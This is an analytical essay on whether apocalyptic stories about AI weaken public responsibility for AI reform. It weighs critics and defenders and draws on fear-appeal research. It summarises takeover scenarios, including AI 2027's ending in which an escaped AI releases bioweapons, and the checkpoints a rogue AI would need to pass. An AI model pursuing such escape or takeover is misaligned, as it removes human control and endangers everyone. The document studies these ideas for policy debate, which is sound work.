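# Do Apocalypse Stories About AI Weaken Public Responsibility? The Evidence, and How to Warn People Without Making Them Give Up

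## What the claim says and what would have to be true

An AI apocalypse story is an account, invented or meant as a forecast, in which artificial intelligence wipes out humanity or causes civilisation to collapse. It is a kind of catastrophe story, which is any account, factual or fictional, in which AI or another force causes disaster on a civilisational scale. A novel about a flood that submerges the world's ports is a catastrophe story, but it is an apocalypse story only if it ends in extinction or collapse. People who study the danger use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The second part includes futures where people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them.

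Critics say that apocalypse stories weaken the public's will to do the slow work of governing AI. Defenders answer that nobody acts on a danger they cannot picture. Both claims are about how audiences respond. The word "apocalypse" comes from Greek words for uncovering, as Russell Johnson, a religious studies scholar at the University of Chicago, points out in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, and predictions of the end are often attempts to say something about the present.

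### Films, warnings and scenarios

The idea of an AI apocalypse appeared first in fiction. In the early 1960s Arthur C. Clarke published "Dial F for Frankenstein", a short story in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious, planes crash, missiles launch and the human race dies out. Most people know the idea from films such as *WarGames* (1983), *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer system turns on its makers and starts a nuclear war, and *The Matrix* (1999). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public over AI, grant that such films help audiences imagine losing control of a machine. But they think the films also leave the impression that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains and not with policy.

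In expert warnings, the same danger is a matter of sober opinion. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, released by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories include Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

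A short preamble explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the sentence was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the worry. The press release also called for action on the harms AI was already causing, and quoted the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying it was not too early to set up institutions. The sentence itself includes neither point, so a reader who saw only those 22 words would have learned how bad things could get but not who should do what.

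Other writing narrates the disaster step by step. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems improve themselves until they slip out of human control. In one ending, called "race", an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone within hours. In the other, called "slowdown", a committee of officials and company leaders votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, partly because its members are afraid and partly because the public is furious. The writers say they aimed to predict accurately, not to urge action. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

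Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) tell an apocalypse story that also urges readers to act. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, with anything like current techniques, every person on Earth will die. They add that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built one yet, and say they wrote the book to rally decision-makers and "regular people". On their campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, they ask readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning the technology. The march will go ahead only if 100,000 people sign up; an undated count on the page stood at 1,056.

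### The claim, link by link

The claim is that hearing apocalypse stories about AI leaves ordinary people feeling less responsible for practical reform, meaning slow, partial measures against a danger, such as laws, standards, audits, liability rules and oversight bodies. Feeling responsible means sensing that acting on a problem is partly your own duty. This claim is easy to confuse with critics' complaint that AI's makers escape blame. *The Other AIs*, The Contrarian's commentary on the warnings of September 2026, calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", a thing onto which people can pass the blame until it disappears. (Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces those warnings to a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic.) Whether members of the public also excuse themselves is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

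Several steps lie between a story and a person's conduct. The person hears the story, believes the danger or doesn't, judges whether anything can be done and whose job it is, and then acts or doesn't. A story can strengthen one of these steps and weaken the next.

People can say they believe something without acting as if it were true. In *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy recalls an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven around the world reported believing that the end was near. Eight per cent named that December, when the Mayan calendar resets. Levy notes that few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Some people who tell a pollster that AI will kill everyone may believe it just as loosely, in which case their inaction needs no special explanation.

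People may sincerely believe something and still give it low priority. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important, and it can fail to rise even when concern is widespread. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in the team's June 2025 survey of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

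The next link is efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one can take it. Psychologists distinguish three kinds. Response efficacy is the belief that the measure itself works, for instance that safety audits catch dangerous systems. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can do one's own part, and collective efficacy is the belief that people can do it together. A person can have one kind without the others. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, cites a British survey by her institute at King's College London in which 70 per cent said that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible for them. That is low self-efficacy, at least about avoiding AI. But she also lists lawsuits, marches against data centres and tens of thousands of letters to members of parliament, all of which depend on people believing that acting in numbers makes a difference.

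Felt responsibility comes after the belief that action works, but doesn't follow from it automatically. Someone can be sure that audits work and equally sure that auditing is the regulator's job.

A story can make a reader more worried about AI while making her feel less responsible for it. Ruth, an imagined school secretary, plans to write to her local council, which is asking residents whether schools should use AI software to flag struggling pupils. Out of ten, she rates her worry about AI at three and her sense that its rules are partly up to people like her at six. One Sunday she reads the race ending of *AI 2027*. In it, a company, a committee and then the machines make the decisions, and by 2029 people who are still uneasy can post angry messages or enjoy the entertainment. Her worry rises to eight, but her sense of responsibility drops to two. A letter about school software now seems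 faintly ridiculous to her, and she never writes it. A survey that measured only worry would record the warning as a success. If she had read the slowdown ending instead, in which public anger helps to force the vote, she might have concluded that letters matter.

Ruth is only one reader, and the claim is about a public. Suppose that ten people in a hundred feel some responsibility for how their country governs AI. An apocalypse story puts off four of them, as it did Ruth, but it also leads five of the other ninety, who had never thought about the subject, to care and feel partly responsible. The total has risen from ten to eleven. For the strong form of the claim to be true, the story must discourage more people than it motivates, and the difference must outlast a passing mood.

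A weaker version of the claim requires only that some other warning would have recruited more people, even if the apocalypse story recruits more than it loses. This is closer to what Trippenbach and colleagues argue, since they would rather talk to the public about jobs and children than about extinction. Evidence for the weaker version doesn't show that apocalypse stories do harm compared with saying nothing.

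### Five ways it could go wrong

Disengagement means withdrawing attention, effort or felt responsibility from a problem that one still believes is real. By this definition, a person who reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and decides that it is wrong has changed their mind rather than disengaged.

The simplest form of disengagement is avoiding the subject. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) complains that everyone went from debating extinction to using AI to plan children's birthday parties. That is an impression, and it doesn't show whether people found the subject too upsetting or just lost interest. Psychic numbing, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for the dulling of feeling in people faced with mass death, goes deeper than dropping a topic, and a person may go numb while still talking about the danger.

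Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. People who feel personally powerless aren't necessarily fatalists, since they may still think that governments could act. Johnson suspects that visions of AI doom encourage fatalism by making the technology look powerful and inevitable. He may be right, but cheerful talk about AI can do the same. Devlin objects to the message that everyone must get on board with AI or be left in the dust, which also presents a human choice as inevitable but doesn't mention an apocalypse. Finding fatalism about AI is therefore not enough to show that apocalypse stories caused it.

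Leaving the matter to experts or governments is harder to judge. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same sequence of events in stories of AI doom as in Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world. In the AI stories, he says, the one who steps in is not God but a technologist who solves the alignment problem by getting the machine to share human values. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contains a more hostile reading, in which talk of catastrophe lets the builders of AI pose as humanity's "reluctant guardians". Still, nearly everyone leaves aircraft safety to specialists and is right to. Delegation becomes a failure when citizens also stop asking whether anyone is doing the work, or stop considering the issue when they vote.

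People may also stay active but focus on the wrong problem. This is the worry behind the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI extinction draws concern away from the harms AI causes now. People could feel as responsible as before, but about a machine that doesn't exist yet instead of, say, biased hiring software.

The last possibility is that people turn to drastic action instead of reform, perhaps because they feel too responsible. A frightened individual might decide that violence is the only option. A frightened state might take drastic measures through law. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns of democracies adopting emergency powers and suspending freedoms. The march for a treaty, by contrast, is lawful and collective, though a worldwide ban goes much further than an audit rule. Some marchers may think audits are a waste of time. Whether that is a loss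 depends on whether a ban is needed, which studies of audiences can't settle.

### What each kind of study can see

No single method covers the whole chain. In experiments, researchers give some people a message, give others a different one or none, and compare their answers. Many of these messages are fear appeals, which describe a danger to change what people think or do. Experiments are good at showing how a text affects belief or concern within minutes, but poor at showing what people do in the following year. Even within one experiment, one link in the chain can change more reliably than another. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), which covers two studies, participants worked with a generative AI to imagine a long-term risk in personal terms. The risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount in both studies, but the effect on attitudes was less consistent and was larger in the second.

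Surveys reach whole populations and can track salience and efficacy over time, but they can't easily show whether a story caused the answers or whether gloomy people seek out gloomy stories. Historians of a film or a campaign can study real votes, marches and treaties, but many other causes were at work at the same time. Cases of violence or withdrawal prove that an outcome can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. All of these methods may miss effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories of existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. The review treats this as evidence against the claim that such stories distract individuals from current harms. It leaves open how the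 stories affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) conclude that the dominant stories about AI distract and mislead the public. Their evidence is 25 interviews with scholars, held in the summer of 2020, and they acknowledge the limits of asking insiders. The interviews show that specialists were worried about the stories, but they don't measure how the stories affect the public. Few researchers have tested whether the stories change people's sense of responsibility, which requires asking members of the public who they think is responsible before and after they encounter the stories.

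## Arguments that apocalypse stories weaken responsibility, and the replies

Critics of AI apocalypse stories tend to make several arguments at once, any one of which could be right while the others are wrong. *Nature* published three of them in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors complained that doomsday talk draws attention away from present harms. They also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine makes governments race to build one, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. And they objected that a narrow group of executives and engineers gets to decide which risks count.

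### Distraction

The distraction hypothesis starts from the premise that newspapers, parliaments and ordinary people can attend to only so many problems, and that talk of extinction uses up some of their attention. If that attention would otherwise have gone to harms AI is causing now, and they are more urgent, each extinction warning leaves those harms a little more neglected.

Hanna and Bender (2024), in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, list many harms from AI, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They accuse company laboratories of misdirecting regulators with reports about imaginary scenarios. As an example, they cite the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender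 call toothless.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the argument more carefully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They point out that governments pass a limited number of laws a year, and that societies already neglect some existential risks on purpose. A large asteroid could kill everyone, yet countries spend little on deflecting one because a strike is so unlikely. They also note that two aims can conflict, since a rule against releasing AI models openly might help to prevent a rogue system but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They oppose making extinction risk a global priority, though they don't want research on it to stop, and they grant that talk of superintelligence gets policymakers interested in AI safety.

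The main reply comes from Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, whose *Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule of risk management. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a cold night damaged the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the supplier had warned against launching, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For a technology that might kill everybody, Price proposes the risk in commercial aviation as a crude upper limit, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. The burden of proof is therefore heavier for anyone who wants to set the danger aside, because they have to be extremely sure.

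Richards and his co-writers would call this Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Price agrees that a tiny probability shouldn't override everything else, but says the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, are reassured by a study in which experienced forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent and AI experts at 3 per cent. By Price's standard both estimates are alarming, because even the lower one is 38,000 times his limit. Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past extinctions, so the disagreement about urgency comes down to how far to trust them.

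Price shows at most that the extreme risk deserves attention. To show that this attention takes nothing away from the other problems, defenders need a further argument, that worries about AI reinforce each other. Somebody who learns that engineers can't fully control their systems has a new reason to distrust the software that screens job applicants. The same regulators, inspections and reporting duties can address both the extreme risk and the other problems, and Price adds that decisions made now may limit the choices available later. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise want people to talk about both.

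Hoes and Gilardi's experiment offers some support for this, as does the testimony of Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once made the distraction argument and later said publicly that he had been wrong. He thought that neither individuals nor the campaigners who influence policy had been distracted. He said that since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on safety and on ethics had repeatedly benefited from each other's work, although they were mostly unwilling to cooperate. This is one informed observer's reading of events, but he was giving up his own earlier position.

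None of this is directly about whether people feel responsible, since a person can rank bias above extinction and still think both are someone else's job. Price, however, argues that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the NASA committees whose duty was to listen to the engineers, so for now the responsibility falls on every institution and individual able to influence the discussion.

### The machine as the actor

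The hidden agency argument is that apocalypse stories hide the people who make decisions about AI. In the sentence "AI will kill us all", AI is the only actor. Someone who hears many such sentences may stop asking who builds the systems, who pays for them and who approves their release. If nobody seems to be deciding anything, citizens have nobody to hold to account and nothing to demand.

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whether or not the executives believe their own warnings, existential risk is a convenient subject for people who would rather not discuss data centres and AI weapons. Ball puts more weight on inevitability. He argues that the industry has taught the public to regard technical progress as something like a law of nature, and so not something they can vote on. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated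 decision-making, makes a similar objection in a position paper. It says the idea that superintelligence will arrive starts as speculation, becomes an assumption, and then constrains every other policy choice.

ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* compares apocalypse stories about AI to predictions made before the year 2000. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people predicted an apocalypse when the date rolled over. The columnist thinks these predictions made a repairable fault look as if it were beyond human control. But the comparison also supports the view that frightening stories can prompt people to act. The columnist acknowledges that the fault took a great deal of repair, testing and coordination. Companies might not have paid for that work if nobody had been frightened.

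Hilliard and her co-authors report that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and seem to place little blame on the humans who made the algorithm. Letting a machine make a decision can therefore shield the people responsible from blame. But this finding is about how people blame others for discrimination. It doesn't show that readers of apocalypse stories feel less responsible themselves.

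The obvious reply is that warnings about AI can identify the people responsible. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Two months later, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to rein in the laboratories after Alexander Wang, an executive at Meta, warned that superintelligence was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang himself told the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable. The warning led Ansari to focus on the industry, whereas *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026), an opinion piece on the same site, treats fear of the technology as a corporate product that hides the industry's aims.

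Hidden agency is therefore a fault in only some apocalypse stories. A writer can usually fix it by making the people responsible the subject of the verb. Stories in which humans really have lost control by the second act tend to make better films, but the fault is harder to fix in them.

### The warning as advertisement

A company that spends hundreds of billions on a technology needs investors and customers to believe the technology is powerful. A warning that it could end the human race makes it sound powerful, so the warning promotes the product even if the person giving it doesn't intend that.

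Serazio, a media scholar at Boston College, wrote *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) while OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market flotations. He says the risk may be real and the warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Other critics are harsher. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), Jones uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology look powerful, and complains that journalists repeat the percentages without asking for evidence. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the warnings belonged to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

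*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a blog post published the day after the *Statement on AI Risk*, proposes a test of whether the industry leaders who signed the statement were sincere. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, which they did not do. But an executive could be frightened and still carry on in the belief that less careful rivals would otherwise fill the gap, which is a convenient belief but might be true.

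Even if the warnings are advertisements, the argument that they weaken the public's sense of responsibility also requires the audience to accept that the technology is beyond ordinary understanding and leave it to its makers. Ball thinks this has happened. He describes a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us can't follow, and says the companies have cultivated it ruthlessly. In a second article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he concludes that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

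If so, he ought to give more weight to people outside the industry. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, is a professor at Berkeley. Brauner and Chan count more than 100 AI professors among the signatories of the 2023 statement. It would be odd to describe all these people as a sales force. Ball might answer that the professors and former employees have absorbed the industry's outlook, but that is a different argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone having something to sell. People within the industry also disagree about the risk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, helped write the essay calling AI's existential risk an illusion.

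The commercial effect of these warnings is also unclear. Lennard reports that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026, and Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. Warnings that put off shoppers and investors are poor advertising, though they could still impress a government that wants powerful weapons. Even if the warnings do help companies sell AI, they may still be true.

### All or nothing

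Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) observes that the AI debate often looks like a choice between utopia and apocalypse. A reader who accepts that these are the only two outcomes may decide that a law requiring audits of hiring software isn't worth writing a letter or attending a public meeting for, since it would neither produce utopia nor prevent extinction. In that case, the story harms practical reform by weakening response efficacy, the belief that an action would work, before it affects the reader's sense of duty.

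This argument is mistaken because partial measures can lower the probability of an all-or-nothing outcome. If a set of safety rules lowered the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9, it would save 80 million of the world's eight billion people on average, even though in practice either everyone or nobody would die. People accept the same reasoning about seat belts, which lower the chance of dying in a crash. The argument works only if partial measures barely change the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to that position, and for someone who agrees with them, an audit rule is useful mainly as a step towards a ban.

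Geographers and political theorists have already had a version of this dispute about climate change. Erik Swyngedouw, a geographer at the University of Manchester, argues that apocalyptic images drain politics of real choices. Cassegard (2015) summarizes his argument alongside those of several allies. Talk of planetary catastrophe presents humanity as a single victim, with everyone in the same boat, so conflicts between rich and poor or between oil companies and the people who live beside their wells seem petty. Climate change then becomes a technical problem for experts and summits to manage. Swyngedouw replies that the boat has lifeboats for its first-class passengers, and that for many people in the global south the apocalypse is already here. *Fetishisms of Apocalypse*, published in The Occupied Times, similarly complains that universal catastrophe makes the difference between a hotel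 cleaner and a hedge fund manager irrelevant.

Swyngedouw thinks the harm is that people will leave the choices to managers, while they go on caring and even acting. He has kept to this view. In *Illiberal Climate Populism* he calls ecology "the new opium for the masses", and in a 2025 lecture, summarised in ECPS's *The Climate Deadlock and the Unbearable Lightness of Climate Populism*, he still described the environmental apocalypse as already under way and unevenly shared.

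Cassegard argues that anger at present damage moves people better than fear of the future. He cites protests against pipelines and mines, the struggles of indigenous peoples, and the Japanese movement against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. These are good examples, but he chose them because they fit his argument. He also says that the rhetoric of coming catastrophe has long been a major force in mobilising environmentalists, which counts against the view that it only pacifies people. His most troubling example is Dark Mountain, a British cultural movement whose founders gave up on preventing catastrophe and reported feeling hopeful as a result, because they were relieved to stop trying to save the planet.

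*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) has the best answer to the all-or-nothing argument as it applies to AI. It distinguishes two ways AI could lead to existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the familiar abrupt, large-scale catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, each survivable, which gradually weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Greenhouse gases work in roughly this way, since the total emissions from many car journeys matter even though no single journey matters much.

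Her illustration is set in 2040, when fake videos have made public argument nearly impossible, criminals have taken over household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets, already weakened by manipulation, collapse, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what has happened. Governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, though no machine in the story decides to kill anyone.

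On this account, ordinary reform reduces the extreme risk because it repairs weaknesses that would make a shock fatal. Even the letter that Ruth, the school secretary, never wrote would have helped a little, since surveillance and lost trust are two of the strains in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks across the whole banking system.

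She doesn't claim that this would be enough, and for decisive risks she wants central controls like those on nuclear weapons. She presents the accumulative route as a scenario and doesn't estimate its probability. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, pointing to Covid-19, which spread disruption everywhere within months. But the world recovered from Covid-19, so the example shows how fast a shock can spread without showing that the damage can be permanent.

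Reform may also help on the decisive route. Richards and his co-writers, who think extinction very unlikely, describe checkpoints that a rogue machine would have to pass to cause it, such as fully automated mines and factories, control over weapons of mass destruction, or the ability to manipulate people into helping it. Keeping AI out of nuclear command and teaching people to recognise manipulation are modest measures that would each make one checkpoint harder to pass. Richards and his co-writers offer the checkpoints as a reason to worry less, but people who are very worried could also use them to decide what to work on.

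### The case for picturing the worst

Fear of the end of civilisation has produced partial reform at least once, according to Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. After the First World War, he writes, nearly every commentator in the West expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. Popular movements grew up around the idea, and statesmen created the League of Nations and signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building. Landau-Taylor is critical of such predictions, and says that people give an apocalypse 20 or 30 years to arrive and then lose interest. He doesn't separate fear from other motives for the treaty, such as the cost of battleships. But a limit on warships is the kind of partial measure that frightened people should despise if the all-or-nothing argument is right.

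Landau-Taylor also quotes a speech by Stanley Baldwin, the former British prime minister, who was certain that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Baldwin told the young men who flew the aircraft that the decision was theirs and that they would bear the responsibility. It is an apocalypse story about as bleak as any, and its point is to make a particular group of people feel responsible. (It also lets the old men off.)

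Some philosophers have turned this way of speaking into a doctrine. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who spent much of his life writing about the atomic bomb, blamed the limits of human imagination. In *The Obsolescence of Human Beings* (1956), he argues that people can produce things whose effects they can't picture. A crew can bomb hundreds of thousands of people, for example, but nobody can mourn that many. He later contrasted ordinary utopians, who imagine a world they can't build, with the people of the atomic age, who can't imagine what they have built. Division of labour makes matters worse, because a worker who makes one component never sees the result and doesn't feel responsible for it.

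Critics say that picturing the end weakens responsibility, but Anders thought responsibility was already weak because people fail to picture it. He urged people to exercise their imagination and have the courage to be afraid. He wanted a fear that drives people into the streets instead of under cover, and that they feel for future generations more than for themselves. However, he had no method for producing this kind of fear rather than the kind that makes people hide.

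In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argues that when experts disagree about what a powerful technology will do, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one. One of his reasons is that people may gamble with their own money, and sometimes have to risk other people's interests, but nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, because it isn't anybody's to lose. Another is that technology moves faster than natural evolution, leaving less time to correct mistakes. Jonas also thought that people learn what they value by seeing it threatened. He says we have a duty to imagine the distant effects of what we do and to let ourselves be moved by them. He adds that it is unfair to mock alarmists when things turn out well, since the alarm was meant to prevent the harm.

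Jonas's rule resembles Price's, with two differences. Price still wants probabilities, while Jonas thinks a threat to humanity's existence should override the usual weighing of odds. Jonas's rule therefore can't settle a choice when both options risk catastrophe, for instance if stopping AI research might leave the world without a defence against an engineered plague. The other difference is political. Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he had in mind, and he was willing to discuss the advantages of a well-informed tyranny, which is a clear example of what Swyngedouw fears.

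### Dupuy's paradox

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher and engineer, went further than either. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, roughly "For an Enlightened Catastrophism"), he claims that people know about the disasters ahead but don't believe what they know. A possible catastrophe doesn't feel real until it happens, and then everyone says it was bound to happen. So he proposes that we treat the catastrophe as a fixed fact about the future in order to prevent it.

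Treating a future disaster as fixed seems to invite fatalism, because people have no reason to act if it will happen whatever they do. Dupuy replies that a fixed future still comes about through what people do, and what they do depends partly on what they expect. His model is post-war French economic planning, in which officials described a future attractive enough to want and credible enough to act on. Firms invested as if the growth were coming, and their investment brought it about.

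A hopeful forecast can help bring about what it predicts, but a forecast of catastrophe can lead people to prevent it. Suppose a forecaster's audience believes her and works harder the worse the news is, so that when she announces a probability *f* of catastrophe, the true probability becomes 0.9 − 0.8*f*. If she says catastrophe is certain, people do so much to prevent it that the chance falls to 10 per cent. If she says there is no danger, they do nothing and the chance is 90 per cent. Both forecasts are wrong. The only forecast that is still correct after people react to it is 50 per cent, the solution to *f* = 0.9 − 0.8*f*. She can honestly announce that figure, but it is an ordinary warning and not a claim that catastrophe is inevitable.

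Dupuy saw the difficulty. He recalls that the prophet Jonah announced the destruction of Nineveh, the people repented, God spared the city, and Jonah was left looking foolish. Dupuy answers that people can work to prevent a catastrophe and succeed, but an accident might always undo their work, so they still see the catastrophe in their future. He has nuclear deterrence in mind, where near misses keep both sides careful. This makes his argument consistent, but it reduces destiny to a small probability that never reaches zero, which a cautious engineer would have accepted from the start.

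Dupuy's proposal is more convincing as a mental exercise. People can rehearse a loss without being sure it will come, as they do when they write a will. Dupuy borrows a fable from Anders in which Noah, tired of warning people who don't listen, dresses in mourning and sits in the street. When the neighbours ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the story will turn out false. The carpenter has heard the worst possible forecast and decided what he can do about it. But he could help because he already had a useful trade and Noah already had a plan for the ark.

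The fable also assumes that the neighbours don't give up when they hear the warning. The forecaster's audience worked harder as the news got worse. But if people work harder only up to a point and give up when they hear that doom is certain, an announcement of certain doom comes true because everyone believed it. Dupuy's advice would then bring about the catastrophe he wants to prevent. Logic alone can't show which way the public would react.

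### What data could refute

If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about biased software than people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against this effect in individuals. To test for it in institutions, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and laws before and after a wave of warnings, which would take longer and give results that are harder to interpret.

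The hidden-agency argument is directly about how responsible people feel, and it is easy to test. A researcher could describe the same disaster twice, once with "the AI" as the subject of the verbs and once with the company, and then ask readers who, including themselves, ought to do something about it. If the answers were the same, that would be evidence against the argument. The all-or-nothing argument predicts that readers of stories with only two endings will support audits and liability rules less than readers of a story like Kasirzadeh's.

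Serazio's claim about effects is testable, since it implies that readers of extinction warnings should think the products more capable and be readier to use them. Experiments on readers can't reveal why an executive gave a warning, but his phrase "intentional or not" makes the motive irrelevant. Swyngedouw's position is harder to test. Chris Methmann, one of the allies Cassegard discusses, treats the failure of a United Nations carbon scheme as a success because it protected business as usual from criticism. If failed policies confirm the theory and successful ones count as mere management, no climate policy could contradict it. The theory's testable prediction is that people who hear of a universal threat hand the problem over to experts.

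Price and Jonas make claims about what people ought to do, so a survey can't refute them, although Jonas's advice would look much worse if fear made most people give up. An experiment could test the disagreement between Dupuy and the critics who fear fatalism. Researchers could tell some people that catastrophe will come and others that it may, then compare how much each group does to prevent it.

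## What research on fear says about when people act and when they turn away

Psychologists have tested since the early 1950s whether frightening volunteers about a danger, mostly to do with their teeth, lungs or driving, leads them to act on it. These fear appeals normally come with a recommendation, such as to stop smoking or get a vaccination. The results are evidence about how believing in a danger relates to acting on it, and how much efficacy matters to that link. They are almost no help in understanding felt responsibility, because people already accept that tasks like brushing their teeth are their own job.

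The idea that too much fear makes people turn away dates from the start of research on fear. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported in 1953 that anxious listeners stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker or put the subject out of their minds. Janis thought of fear as a drive that people want to relieve. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* explains that he expected people to follow the advice if it relieved their fear and to ignore the threat if it didn't. He also expected moderate fear to persuade better than mild or intense fear.

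### Three models of a frightened reader

Ronald Rogers, an American psychologist, proposed protection motivation theory in 1975. In his theory, someone who hears a warning about tetanus judges how bad the disease would be, how likely she is to get it and how well the vaccine works. Rogers at first multiplied these judgements together, so if any of them was zero, she would have no motivation to act. In 1983 he dropped the simple multiplication and added self-efficacy, which here means her judgement of whether she can get to a clinic.

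An extinction warning with no advice presents a threat that is as severe as possible, and perhaps likely, but gives readers no reason to think that any response would work. The theory predicts that they will do little or nothing, because they have weighed it up and acting doesn't seem worth the trouble. They can reach that conclusion without panicking or being in denial.

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed the extended parallel process model, published in 1992, to give fear itself a larger role. In the model, a reader first judges the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, she stops there. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers whether she can do anything that would work. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, explain that her response then depends on how the threat she perceives compares with her efficacy,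 meaning her belief that she can act effectively. If efficacy is greater, she tries to reduce the threat, which Witte calls danger control. If the threat is greater, she tries to get rid of the fear instead, which is called fear control. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who doesn't think he can give up texting at the wheel and so persuades himself that he can text safely.

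On this model, an extinction warning that gives readers nothing to do is about the worst message possible. A reader may dismiss the author as a crank or stop reading about AI, and only the second reaction counts as disengagement. Psychic numbing differs from both, since a numb person has little fear left to control. Not all readers will react in these ways, though. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) points out that when a message doesn't address whether people can act or whether acting would work, they rely on their own experience and beliefs. A veteran campaigner might think of something to do without the author's help.

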